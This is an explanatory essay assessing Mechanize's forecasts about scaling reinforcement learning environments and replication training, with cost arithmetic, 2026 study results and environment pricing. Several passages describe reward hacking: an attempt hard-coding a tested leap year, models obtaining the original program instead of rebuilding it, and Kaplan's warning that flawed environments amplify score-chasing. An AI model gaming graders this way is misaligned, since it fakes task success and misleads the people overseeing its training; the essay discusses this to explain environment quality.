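# Mechanize's essays on reinforcement learning environments and replication training

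## What does "The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL" argue, and do its numbers hold?

Mechanize, a San Francisco company founded in 2025, builds practice environments for AI models and sells them to the leading AI labs, but doesn't train models itself. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil write its essays. Erdil had earlier estimated AI training costs for the research group Epoch AI. "The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL," published in mid-2025, forecasts that labs will train the next generation of AI agents by reinforcement learning across thousands of environments, using about a thousand times as much computation as the best-documented run at the time.

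### Reinforcement learning on one small task

Labs train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

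Suppose a short program that converts dates into words crashes on 29 February. An RL environment for this bug is a simulated workspace with a copy of the code, a command line for running it, and an instruction to fix the crash. The model opens the files, edits them and runs the program. When the model stops, an automatic scoring program called the grader runs a set of tests and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

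The model attempts the same task many times so that the training procedure has scores to compare. The number of attempts is called the group size. Say 16 attempts succeed in a group of 64. The method that the Chinese lab DeepSeek used for its R1 model subtracts the group's average (0.25) from each score and divides by the spread (0.43), so each success counts as +1.73 and each failure as −0.58. Training then shifts the model towards whatever the 16 successful attempts did differently. If all 64 fail or all 64 succeed, the scores are identical and the task contributes nothing to training. The grader matters as much as the task's difficulty. If the only leap year its tests check is 2024, an attempt that hard-codes that one date earns full marks and training reinforces the trick, which researchers call reward hacking.

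### The argument from GPT-3

OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. Before then, a developer who wanted a good translator or classifier took a pretrained model and fine-tuned it on examples of that one task. GPT-3 could learn many such tasks from a few examples in the prompt, often outperforming models fine-tuned for them. The main change OpenAI had made was to increase scale.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* that RL was still at its pre-GPT-3 stage. Labs pretrained a large model and then tuned it on a small number of specialised environments, and the skills it gained there decayed quickly outside them. They expected labs to switch to training across thousands of diverse environments, and the resulting models to adapt quickly to tasks that no environment had covered.

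The doubtful step is the one from many environments to general ability. The June essay relies on the analogy to support it, and *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), published three weeks earlier, gives the fuller reasoning. Erdil and colleagues observe that models already beat most engineers on narrow coding tasks, yet any engineer who used them had to watch them closely. They call this weak generalisation "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem", though they grant that current learning algorithms are far less efficient than the human brain, which sceptics take as a sign that the whole approach is doomed. They argue that agents in 2025 lacked the right data, just as the digital text available in 1980 would have been too little to train GPT-4, however much computing power was available. In their view, an optimiser with only a few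 tasks finds a model that overfits to them, while richer, more varied tasks push it towards a model with general skills.

Mechanize proposes training models first on recordings of professionals doing the work, because a model that fails every attempt gets no useful signal, and then with RL in custom environments. It considers the environments of 2025 crude, and asks the reader to imagine learning software engineering without internet access, virtual machines, or ever working with more than two people at once. It acknowledges that a grader cannot easily score some things, such as whether code will be maintainable or whether an agent has understood a customer who isn't sure what he wants. It also hopes for models that learn on the job from their own successes and failures, as people do.

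Neither essay reports an experiment. The claim that diversity in RL training produces generality is a reasonable bet, but its only support is the precedent of pretraining.

### The 10,000-year estimate

Barnett and colleagues estimate how much RL a GPT-3 moment would take. Their measure is "model-facing task-time", which is how long people would need to do all the distinct tasks that a model trains on. They start from DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, and estimate that it trained on roughly 600,000 maths problems that would take a person five minutes each. That makes 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years of work around the clock, which they round to six. They estimate that R1's RL stage used about 6e23 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and 6e23 is a 6 followed by 23 zeros) and that a frontier pretraining run uses about 6e26. That is a thousand times more compute, so they scale six years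 up to 6,000 and settle on "~10k years" as the likely order of magnitude.

"The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL" compares this requirement with Windows Server 2008 and the video game GTA V, each of which took roughly 10,000 years of human effort by the estimates it cites. The units do not quite match, because six years of "continuous" effort counts nights and weekends, while estimates of software projects normally count working years of about 2,000 hours. On that scale, 6,000 continuous years are about 26,000 working years, so the comparison understates the requirement by a factor of about four.

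The multiplication by 1,000 is safe only if everything else stays as it was for R1. Written out, the relation is

task-time = total compute ÷ (passes × group size × compute per hour of task),

where a pass is one run through the whole set of tasks and the last term covers a single attempt. Barnett and colleagues state the assumption about passes and group size openly and say they have little data on either. The compute spent per hour of task they leave implicit.

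The values for R1 come from Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, which is Erdil's earlier work and the source of the 6e23 figure. He took about 8,000 training steps and an average answer length of 4,000 tokens from the charts in DeepSeek's paper. The paper did not give the number of questions per step or the group size, so he used 1,024 and 64 from an earlier DeepSeek project and called this the biggest uncertainty in his calculation. Those figures imply 8.2 million draws from the question set. If the set held 600,000 problems, each would have come up about 14 times, and the model would have attempted it nearly 900 times. The figures also imply 48,000 tokens for every hour of human work.

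Any of these values could change in a larger run. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* gives group sizes from a few attempts to hundreds. Longer tasks can take far more tokens per human hour. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 wrote about a million tokens on tasks that take people an hour and a half, or 14 times R1's rate. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the target at 6e26 FLOP.

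| Assumption | Task-time needed (years) |
|---|---|
| As in the essay | 6,000 |
| Group size of 256, up from 64 | 1,500 |
| Group size of 8, down from 64 | 48,000 |
| One pass over the tasks, down from 14 | about 80,000 |
| 14 times as many tokens per hour of human work | about 400 |
| R1 had 60,000 RL problems, a tenth of the essay's figure | 600 |
| R1's RL stage used 1.8e23 FLOP, not 6e23 | about 20,000 |

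The last two rows are there because both R1 figures look wrong. The 600,000 is a count of reasoning samples, not RL problems. By Epoch AI's account, DeepSeek generated about 600,000 reasoning samples with a checkpoint that had already gone through RL, added 200,000 samples of other kinds, and fine-tuned the base model on all of them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since revised to cover R1, describes the same step. The essay's six-year figure is therefore based on worked answers that the model wrote. The RL stage could have used far fewer distinct problems, and the 60,000 in the table is only an illustration.

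Erdil noted at the time that DeepSeek had not explicitly stated how much compute its RL used. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), now reports using 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, the first version, and about 80 more hours for R1, or roughly 142,000 chip-hours in total. At the chip speed Epoch AI assumes, the 198 hours could not have yielded the essay's 6e23 FLOP even if every chip had run at its theoretical maximum. At the 23% utilisation Epoch AI infers for DeepSeek's pretraining, the two runs together come to about 1.8e23 FLOP, less than a third of the essay's figure.

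Some of the errors raise the estimate and others lower it, so 10,000 years may still be a reasonable middle guess. But plausible inputs give anything from a few hundred years to tens of thousands, and several of them can change at once. The data don't support the essay's claim that its figure is "likely to be the correct order of magnitude". A better-supported conclusion is that RL at pretraining scale needs vastly more task material than R1 had, unless labs reuse each task much more heavily or let models think much longer on each.

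### Where the analogy strains

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on text that people had already written for other reasons. Barnett and colleagues estimate that typing out its 300 billion tokens would take tens of thousands of years. By contrast, there was no existing collection of 50 million hours of tasks with graders. They acknowledge this difficulty and ask the reader to imagine writing a pretraining corpus by hand. To address it, they propose replication training, in which the model rebuilds existing software and the original program defines the correct behaviour, but they concede that good tests for such tasks require "substantial engineering effort".

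"The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL" also argues that RL could grow to the size of pretraining without substantially raising overall costs, because compute dominates training expenses. This is true if it means that the tasks would be cheap compared with the chips. But spending on the chips would rise substantially. If RL starts at a fifth of pretraining compute, raising it to match pretraining increases total compute by two thirds. At the price Epoch AI uses for DeepSeek's hardware, 6e26 FLOP costs about $1.2 billion.

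Ord's objection is more fundamental, because it concerns how much a model can learn from each unit of computation. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. The correct next token can provide up to 16 bits of information early on, and he estimates that it provides about 3 for most of the run. In RL with a pass-or-fail grader, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives at most one bit, and it receives a full bit only if it was succeeding half the time. On long agentic tasks, an attempt may run to a million tokens. Ord concludes that frontier RL provides roughly a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining does, and that the gap widens as tasks get longer. This is awkward for Mechanize's plan to train models on the equivalent of "month-long human development efforts".

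R1 shows both the strength and the limit of this argument. On Erdil's figures, which are probably too high, its RL stage had about 520 million attempts and so delivered at most 520 million bits. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens, at 3 bits each, offered about 44 trillion bits, more than 80,000 times as many. Yet RL turned an ordinary chat model into one that roughly matched o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on benchmarks. Ord allows for this. He says that his figures are upper limits and that bits differ in value, since it is nearly always worth knowing whether an attempt succeeded, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little. Part of the explanation, as Erdil notes, is that RL works much better on a strong base model, which succeeds often enough to produce a signal. Selecting among things a model can already sometimes do takes far less information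 than teaching them from scratch. A grader can also award partial credit, for instance by the share of tests passed, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits that way.

Ord hypothesizes from the information argument that RL will give models deep skill in the areas that labs choose to train and little elsewhere. The argument does not show that large-scale RL fails, but his hypothesis contradicts the GPT-3 analogy. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that nobody had in mind, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics, so each new GPT surprised even its makers. RL, by contrast, covers only what somebody built an environment for. As historical evidence, he cites DeepMind's game-playing agents, for which training on one Atari game usually hindered learning another.

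That evidence is weaker than it looks, because those agents had no language pretraining and were trained on one game and then tested on the next, whereas Barnett and colleagues propose training on thousands of environments together. Still, Ord has identified an assumption in the GPT-3 comparison, that the training data will be diverse. Internet text was already diverse, but an RL curriculum is only as diverse as its builders make it. A curriculum consisting largely of software-rebuilding tasks would be enormous but still narrow in Ord's sense.

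### How far RL had scaled by the end of 2026

In 2025, RL used far less compute than pretraining. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* used Erdil's estimate to put R1's RL at about 20% of its pretraining compute, though DeepSeek's own chip-hours put it closer to 5%. For Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, the share was below 1%. The Epoch analysis also noted that OpenAI used ten times as much compute for o3 as for o1, almost certainly referring to the RL stage, and released o3 only four months after o1. It projected that, at that pace, RL compute would reach the frontier of total training compute by 2026, and its growth would then slow to the general rate of about fourfold a year. It also warned that a shortage of suitable problems could stall this growth. Mechanize was founded to sell products that address that shortage.

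The essay was right about the importance of RL. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains therefore came from RL and other work after pretraining. The best numbers come from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues against using pretraining loss as the yardstick for slowing AI development. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, before any RL, so lower is better. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, gives the figures from his charts. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. With a loss of 0.902, o3 scores 149. GPT-4.5, for which OpenAI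 had scaled up pretraining instead, has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137.

This is good evidence that RL bits are worth having, but weaker evidence about breadth, because an index built from benchmarks favors what labs train for.

The number of environments has also grown as predicted. Anthropic runs thousands of them, according to the same report. But Kaplan warns that under heavy optimisation, a flaw in the reward of even one environment can amplify bad behaviour and a tendency to chase scores, and that some recent safety incidents were partly caused by faulty environments. RL appears to be less tolerant of flawed tasks than pretraining is of bad web pages, which adds the cost of checking tasks to the cost of making them.

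The forecast of scale has done worse. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, according to Kaplan. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from Anthropic that this total includes RL. Even if RL took half of such a run, it would use at most 5e25 FLOP, a twelfth of the 6e26 that Barnett and colleagues had in mind. By their conversion, that would require about 500 years of tasks. Vladimir Nesov points out in the thread that because the statement covers only "most" models, it is compatible with larger totals for Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable. Some model may therefore have had an RL stage of 6e26 FLOP, but many leading models did not.

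Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. The essay's arithmetic leaves out such improvements because it holds the learning method fixed at R1's and estimates how much more of the same training a lab would need. The companion essay treats algorithms as less important than data. A method that learns more from each attempt needs less compute to reach a given level of skill, and may also need fewer tasks.

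A company can also spend heavily on compute even if its training runs are modest. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At DeepSeek's prices, a run of 1e26 FLOP would cost around $200 million, about 2% of that. Serving customers, generating synthetic data and running experiments, including some RL experiments, all use part of the rest.

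The forecast that RL compute would become comparable to pretraining compute, whatever their absolute sizes, is harder to check because labs usually keep their training compute secret. Anthropic's disclosure gives an upper limit on the total but not the split between pretraining and RL. One indirect sign is an observation by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled when reasoning models arrived in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same about a year later. The second jump, nostalgebraist suggests, could simply be the result of Anthropic adopting large-scale RL later. The more common explanation is that coding agents had begun to speed up Anthropic's research, and there isn't yet enough public data to tell which is right.

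## How does replication training work, and has anyone tried it?

In the replication training that Barnett and colleagues propose, each task consists of a detailed specification and an existing reference program whose behaviour the model must match. A grader then checks whether the model's version behaves identically. The target can be a whole program or a single feature. They suggest starting with simple command-line tools and expect the method to extend easily to websites, professional software and games.

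### One task from start to score

The June essay's example is a command-line tool of 10,000 lines that encrypts and decrypts files. Barnett and colleagues don't describe the steps, but someone building a task around it might compile the original tool, run it on 400 inputs, and record what it prints, which files it writes and its exit code (a number that signals success or failure). Most inputs would be ordinary files, but some would be awkward, such as an empty file or an encrypted file missing its last few bytes. The builder would then set up a workspace with the specification and a compiler, but without an internet connection, the original source code or the tests.

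The model reads the specification, writes code for the cipher, the file format and the command-line options, and compiles it. If the workspace includes a runnable copy of the original, the model can encrypt the same file with both programs and look for the first byte that differs. When the model stops, the grader recompiles the submission from scratch, runs it on the 400 inputs and compares the results with the recorded ones. Suppose 368 match and the other 32 fail because the program mishandles passwords with accented letters. The attempt scores 0 under the essay's all-or-nothing criterion, whereas a grader that gave partial credit would score it 0.92.

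Many encryption tools mix random bytes into each file, so encrypting the same file twice gives two different results, and even the original program would fail an exact comparison. The builder has to either fix the random numbers in advance or test whether each program can decrypt the other's files.

Barnett and colleagues write that such a task requires a model to understand long instructions, carry them out without errors, notice and fix its earlier mistakes, maintain quality over work that would take a person a month, and keep going when a solution merely looks good enough. Encryption is a good test of precision because one wrong constant in the cipher can corrupt every file.

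Mechanize argues that replication training can scale because software, like text, is abundant on the internet. People have already written it for their own purposes, and an environment builder can run a working program to find the correct output for any input.

Public versions of the task usually give the model less information than the essay suggests. The model gets the user documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not read, and must work out the rest by experimenting. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), a study of agents that divide work among parallel helpers, the instructions require the agents to reproduce every option, output format and edge case.

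### What the tests miss

Tests cover a finite number of inputs, so passing them all cannot prove that two programs behave identically. If a rebuilt program is wrong on one input in a thousand, it has a 67% chance of passing 400 tests drawn at random. Test writers can catch more errors by deliberately choosing inputs that are likely to expose them, but this only helps with cases they think of.

In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, for example, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) ask models to rebuild scientific software from samples of its input and output, then test the rebuilt software on hidden inputs. One model wrote a program for repairing robot description files that passed all six visible cases. The program failed on a hidden case because it tried to convert an unfamiliar category label to a whole number.

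Exact comparison can also reject correct work. Two programs may describe the same three-dimensional shape in different file layouts, for example, so Li and colleagues wrote separate comparison rules for different kinds of scientific output. The problem is greater with graphical software. *SWE-Recreation* (Xu and Yu, 2026) has agents rebuild 54 websites and Android apps, and a judge decides from screenshots whether the copy meets each of 1,446 hidden requirements. Barnett and colleagues call the grading of replication tasks objective and direct, which fits the encryption tool much better than a website or a game.

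Reward hacking is a risk here too, since a model may get hold of the original program instead of rebuilding it. *Thinking Before Thinking* forbids such shortcuts in its instructions, but a model can still take them. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) uses two program-rebuilding tasks, chosen partly because reward hacking was less frequent on them than on others.

Barnett and colleagues concede that engineers rarely need an exact copy of existing software. The exceptions include moving a program to a new platform, replacing an old system, and clean-room work, in which engineers rebuild a program without seeing its code. Replication also leaves out a step that ordinary projects require, deciding what the software should do, because the original program already defines that. So they expect the method to produce agents that can complete complex projects from precise designs,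 but doubt that it will produce good managers or planners. They call replication training a bridge to a later paradigm.

### When almost every attempt fails

The essay doesn't work through a difficulty with month-long tasks, which is that the model learns nothing from a group of attempts if they all fail. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a group of 64 has only a 47% chance of including at least one success. At a 0.1% success rate, that chance falls to about 6%.

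Success at rebuilding whole programs is often very rare. On ProgramBench, a public test with 200 such tasks, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B passed about 35% of the behavioural tests on average but fully reproduced only one program. An all-or-nothing grader would have given nearly all of that work a score of zero.

Partial credit recovers some of the signal. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, score each attempt by the fraction of required checks it passes, so 3 out of 12 earns 0.25. They calculate that with eight attempts and a 5% success rate, pass-or-fail scoring leaves 66% of groups with no signal. With partial credit, the model can still learn which failed attempt came closest. Their tasks involve changing existing code, and an attempt that breaks anything that used to work scores zero, no matter how many new checks it passes.

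Replication from scratch has no earlier behaviour to protect, so that safeguard doesn't carry over directly. If every test counts equally, a model can earn credit for help messages and error handling while its cipher is still wrong. Builders could give the central functions more weight, but they would have to decide which functions are central in each program.

Labs can also choose tasks near the limit of the model's ability. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reserve 60% of their sampling budget for tasks the model has solved at least once, favouring those with a recent success rate of about a quarter. Another 20% goes to tasks it has never solved, and they temporarily stop sampling a task after repeated failures. This uses compute more efficiently but postpones the hardest projects.

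*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead restarts failed attempts from the middle. Suppose a task has ten stages and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will complete only 0.6% of attempts from the beginning, but 8% of those that resume halfway with the first five stages correct. Over 64 attempts, that raises the chance of at least one success from 32% to over 99%.

SPROUT saves the disk contents and the conversation after every turn so that attempts can be restarted from those points. When an attempt fails, the same model reads the grader's feedback, picks a point to return to and writes the next step from there. Each training group has eight attempts: two from the beginning and three continuations of each. The training data leaves out the diagnosis of the failure so that the model learns to make the correction without it.

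Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B to repair reported problems in existing code. On a hard set of similar repairs, its success rate rose from 62.7% to 74.5% with standard RL and to 84.3% with SPROUT. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult command-line tasks, standard RL lowered the score from 49.4% to 39.3%, while SPROUT raised it to 64.0%. A training step took 2.28 hours with SPROUT, compared with 3.77 hours with standard RL.

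Much of the benefit comes from the diagnosis. In a separate test without training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna solved 85.8% of tasks with the full method, but only 49.6% when it resumed from a saved point without a written next step. The method should suit replication, because a failed test identifies an exact input for which the two programs produce different outputs, but Liu and colleagues did not try it on program reproduction.

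### ProgramGym

*ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) is a public attempt to build replication environments at scale. The team searched GitHub for C, C++, Go and Rust projects with at least 200 stars, filtered the results to 30,459 candidates, and produced 1,648 environments from them. Many candidates failed to build on Linux, needed a display or took over an hour to compile. The team also ran out of budget, so the 5% yield understates how much of the pool is usable.

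AI agents did most of the construction. For each project, an agent wrote one script to download the necessary tools and another to compile the program offline. Other agents divided the code into modules and wrote tests for each, guided by reports of which lines the existing tests had not yet reached. A test had to pass four checks:

- The original program passes it.
- A second run gives the same result.
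- A dummy program with no meaningful output fails it.
- An automatic review against 37 rules finds no serious weakness, such as checking nothing except the exit code.

This produced 665,512 tests, about 404 per program, which on average ran 73% of the relevant code. The checks remove broken, unstable and empty tests. They give less assurance that a suite will reject a program that is almost right, because the dummy is easy to tell apart from a correct program and a test can run a line of code without revealing a mistake in it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that passing the tests shows agreement only on the behaviour tested.

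Building the environments took 137 billion tokens, or 83 million per environment. The project's numbers allow a rough check of the abundance argument. If each of the 30,459 candidates took a person a month to rebuild, together they would provide about 2,500 years of work. If each took a year, they would provide about 30,000 years, slightly more than the 26,000 that the essay's scaling implies, so there may be enough raw material. On the same assumptions, the finished environments would provide between 137 and 1,648 years of work. By a measure based on code size and dependencies, 1,492 of them are easy and only five are hard. Yang and colleagues chose this mix because tasks far beyond current models yield almost no successful attempts to learn from.

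Yang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.8-27B by supervised fine-tuning, not RL. They recorded a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, attempting the tasks and filtered the recordings by the share of tests passed. Qwen learned to predict the recorded actions, rather than attempting the tasks itself and being graded during training.

They evaluated the model on ProgramBench with both Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and Program-Agent, their own agent workflow. Program-Agent first studies the original program, then alternates between writing code and comparing its program with the original, for up to five rounds. In the table, "almost solved" means passing at least 95% of a program's tests.

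| Qwen3.8-27B | Agent software | Tests passed | Almost solved | Fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Claude Code | 34.87% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Fine-tuned | Claude Code | 42.84% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Untrained | Program-Agent | 55.71% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Fine-tuned | Program-Agent | 56.25% | 4.5% | 0.5% |

Training added eight percentage points with Claude Code but only half a point with Program-Agent, perhaps because fine-tuning taught habits of organisation that the workflow already supplies. Imitating DeepSeek-V4-Flash may also have had little more to offer, since that model scored 57.68% with Claude Code.

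With Claude Code, the share of programs on which Qwen passed at least three quarters of the tests fell from 18% to 9.5% after training, a decline that the average doesn't show. The fine-tuned model produced more programs that partly worked and fewer that nearly matched the original, the opposite of the precision that Barnett and colleagues want replication to teach. Yang and colleagues tested only on ProgramBench, so their results give no evidence of transfer to other kinds of work.

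### Other public training runs

Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MindForge*, tested for transfer. They recorded GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, rebuilding 562 command-line programs without access to the source code. They then fine-tuned the older Qwen3.6-27B on 973 of these recordings. They kept recordings that ended in a program that compiled, without requiring it to pass behavioural tests. The average share of ProgramBench tests that Qwen passed rose from 37.98% to 49.51%.

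The fine-tuned model also improved on all seven other software benchmarks tested. Its score rose from 1.76% to 15.92% on DeepSWE, which involves adding features to existing projects, and from 68.80% to 73.84% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of bug repairs. These gains give some support to the essay's claim that replication teaches general engineering skills, but their cause is uncertain. The trained model used nearly six times as many tokens on ProgramBench, so some of its gain there may come from working longer. Training it to imitate GLM-5.2 on other long coding tasks might have helped as much.

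Li and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of replication. They too used supervised fine-tuning, training Qwen3.8-27B on successful reconstructions of scientific software, and compared the result with versions trained on the same number of tokens from four other collections. The reconstruction data gave the best average on all four evaluations, three of which used ordinary terminal tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2, the score rose from 47.94% to 53.56%.

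The closest public example of replication training with RL comes from Xiaomi and several universities. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents remove a working feature from an existing codebase, describe what it did, and write tests by running the original code. The model being trained then had to rebuild the feature. This fits the essay's definition, which includes features within larger products. They made 5,545 such tasks and trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 on them, with 32 attempts per task and pass-or-fail scoring. Before training, they discarded tasks that a frontier model always passed or always failed, to avoid groups of attempts with no training signal. They also had an agent search each environment for leaked solutions, and rejected environments where a leak let the agent bypass the work.

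MiMo improved on all five outside benchmarks. Its DeepSWE score rose from 10.0% to 21.7%, and the share of ProgramBench programs it almost solved rose from 4.5% to 21.5%. Practice on single features thus carried over to whole programs, and it produced more near-perfect results, which declined in ProgramGym. RL with strict grading may be better than imitation at teaching a model to finish programs, but this comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments used different models and tasks.

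Ye and colleagues also varied the number of tasks and found that more verified tasks helped, as Mechanize predicted. The DeepSWE score was 17.6% after training on 1,000 tasks, 19.1% on 3,000 and 21.7% on 5,545. Training on about 8,000 tasks that hadn't been cleaned and filtered gave 17.1%, less than training on 1,000 verified ones.

These tasks are small, however, with a median original solution of 142 lines, far from the month-long projects in the essay. Pass-or-fail scoring also worked partly because Ye and colleagues had removed the tasks where success was too rare. No major lab appears to have published an account of training models with RL to rebuild whole programs. Z.ai's technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes more than 10,000 RL environments for software engineering, but the company built them from problems reported on GitHub and the changes that fixed them. Labs rarely disclose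 everything they train on, so the lack of published examples is weak evidence that none uses the method.

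## How do the essays fit the company's business of selling environments?

The essays describe a shortage of good RL environments, and Mechanize sells RL environments. Its tasks simulate ordinary engineering work, such as adding a feature, reorganising a codebase or debugging an application. Mechanize doesn't name its customers on its website, but TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that the company was working with Anthropic.

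### Investors, staff and pay

Mechanize's backers include Nat Friedman, who used to run the code-hosting site GitHub; Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe; and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, has also invested, and Mechanize lists Jeff Dean of Google as a backer in a 2026 job advert. So at least two investors have worked for labs that buy environments or might buy them.

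In April 2026 Mechanize announced that it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, so the new investors received less than 2% of the company. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* lists them as Marco Mascorro, Adam D'Angelo and Devendra Chaplot.

In spring 2025 Mechanize offered its first product engineer between $300,000 and $600,000 a year, including equity. By 2026 the base salary alone was $300,000 for junior engineers, $350,000 for the next level up and $400,000 for senior engineers. Mechanize told applicants that top performers could earn more in bonuses than in salary.

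Mechanize had 35 staff in August 2026, according to Dina (2026) in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*. If they each earned $350,000, base pay would be about $12 million a year, more than the whole April round. Sales therefore probably pay for much of the work.

### The $2,400 task

*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, August 2025) sets out the commercial argument. A lab with a fixed budget can buy a few carefully made tasks or many cheap ones, which will be less varied and give weaker reward signals. The essay predicted that within about a year labs would choose quality and pay "a few thousand dollars per task" to train their flagship models.

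The argument starts from what it costs to train on a task. At the time, xAI charged $15 per million output tokens for its Grok 4 model. Erdil and colleagues had seen attempts at frontier tasks average about 100,000 tokens, and they cited an Epoch AI finding that this length was growing fivefold a year, which would bring it to 500,000. With a group size of 64, one training run costs

500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 attempts = $480 per task.

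Mechanize assumes that a lab uses each task five times across its research and production runs, for a lifetime compute cost of $2,400. At the mid-2025 figure of 100,000 tokens, five uses cost $480, close to the $500 or so per task that Mechanize estimates labs should already have been paying. It argues that spending only $100 on a task that will use $2,400 of compute is like putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari.

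The first weak step is that Erdil and colleagues treat the API price xAI charges outside developers as the opportunity cost of the compute, because xAI could have sold those tokens instead. This is correct if a lab is short of chips and has customers waiting to pay the full price. If the lab has spare capacity, or would have to cut its price to sell more, the true cost is lower.

Erdil's earlier estimate for DeepSeek-R1 suggests that compute could cost much less. His figures imply about 2.1 trillion tokens of RL for roughly $1.2 million, or just under 60 cents per million tokens. At that rate, the lifetime compute for a task would cost about $90 instead of $2,400. Grok 4 is probably a larger and more expensive model than R1, so $90 is too low for a frontier lab, but the range is wide. Reducing the group size from 64 attempts to 16 would also lower the essay's $2,400 to $600.

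The second weak step is inferring task prices from compute costs. Erdil and colleagues argue that data and compute are complementary, so a lab that greatly underinvests in one wastes most of what it spends on the other. This is a good reason to spend a substantial amount on tasks, but it doesn't show that the two amounts should be similar. Complementary goods can differ greatly in price, as a Ferrari and a good set of tyres do.

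A simple model makes the missing assumption visible. Suppose a lab has a fixed budget, pays *s* to buy each task and *c* for the compute to train on it, and finds that a task's usefulness grows in proportion to *s* raised to some power *e*. If the usefulness of separate tasks adds up, the lab gets the most from its budget when

*s* ÷ (*s* + *c*) = *e*.

The lab would spend as much on tasks as on compute only if *e* were one half, meaning that doubling the price of a task made it 41% more useful. In the comments on a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, one commenter objects to Mechanize's argument that environment spending may be closer to a tenth of compute spending. That ratio would be right if doubling the price made a task only about 6.5% more useful, and the best price would then be $240.

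In the model, the best price for any fixed *e* rises in proportion to the compute spent on each task, as Erdil and colleagues predict. But the level of the price depends on *e*, about which they offer no evidence.

### What labs pay

Less than a year after the essay was published, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups, frontier labs and newer labs for Epoch AI's newsletter. Several interviewees agreed on rough prices.

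| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Typical task | $200 to $2,000 |
| Especially complex software engineering task | up to $20,000, but rarely |
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Supply contract | often six to seven figures a quarter |

The top of the usual price range is just below the "few thousand dollars" that Erdil and colleagues predicted. If their $2,400 figure for compute is right, labs were paying between 8% and 83% as much for a task as for the compute to train on it. The commenter's figure of one tenth is near the bottom of that range, and Mechanize's figure of equal spending is above it. Barber and Denain took the $2,400 from Mechanize, so their article isn't independent evidence for it. Many of the people quoted on prices also sell environments, although a researcher at one of the newer labs gave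 the same price range.

A lab can pay much less for a task than the work in it is worth, because the supplier can sell the same task to several labs. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A builder who sells a $600 task to four labs earns $2,400 from it, so the essay may be more accurate about how much work goes into a task than about what each lab pays.

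Labs pay partly for protection against cheating. The interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality, and one founder said that achieving it takes many rounds of revision. Tasks must also be hard but solvable. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One lab researcher complained that suppliers use AI to hastily build buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training.

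Total spending on environments has grown quickly. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. At $1,000 each, $1 billion would buy a million tasks, and training on those tasks would use $2.4 billion of compute by Mechanize's method. Barber and Denain expect spending on compute to remain far larger than spending on environments. They cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026.

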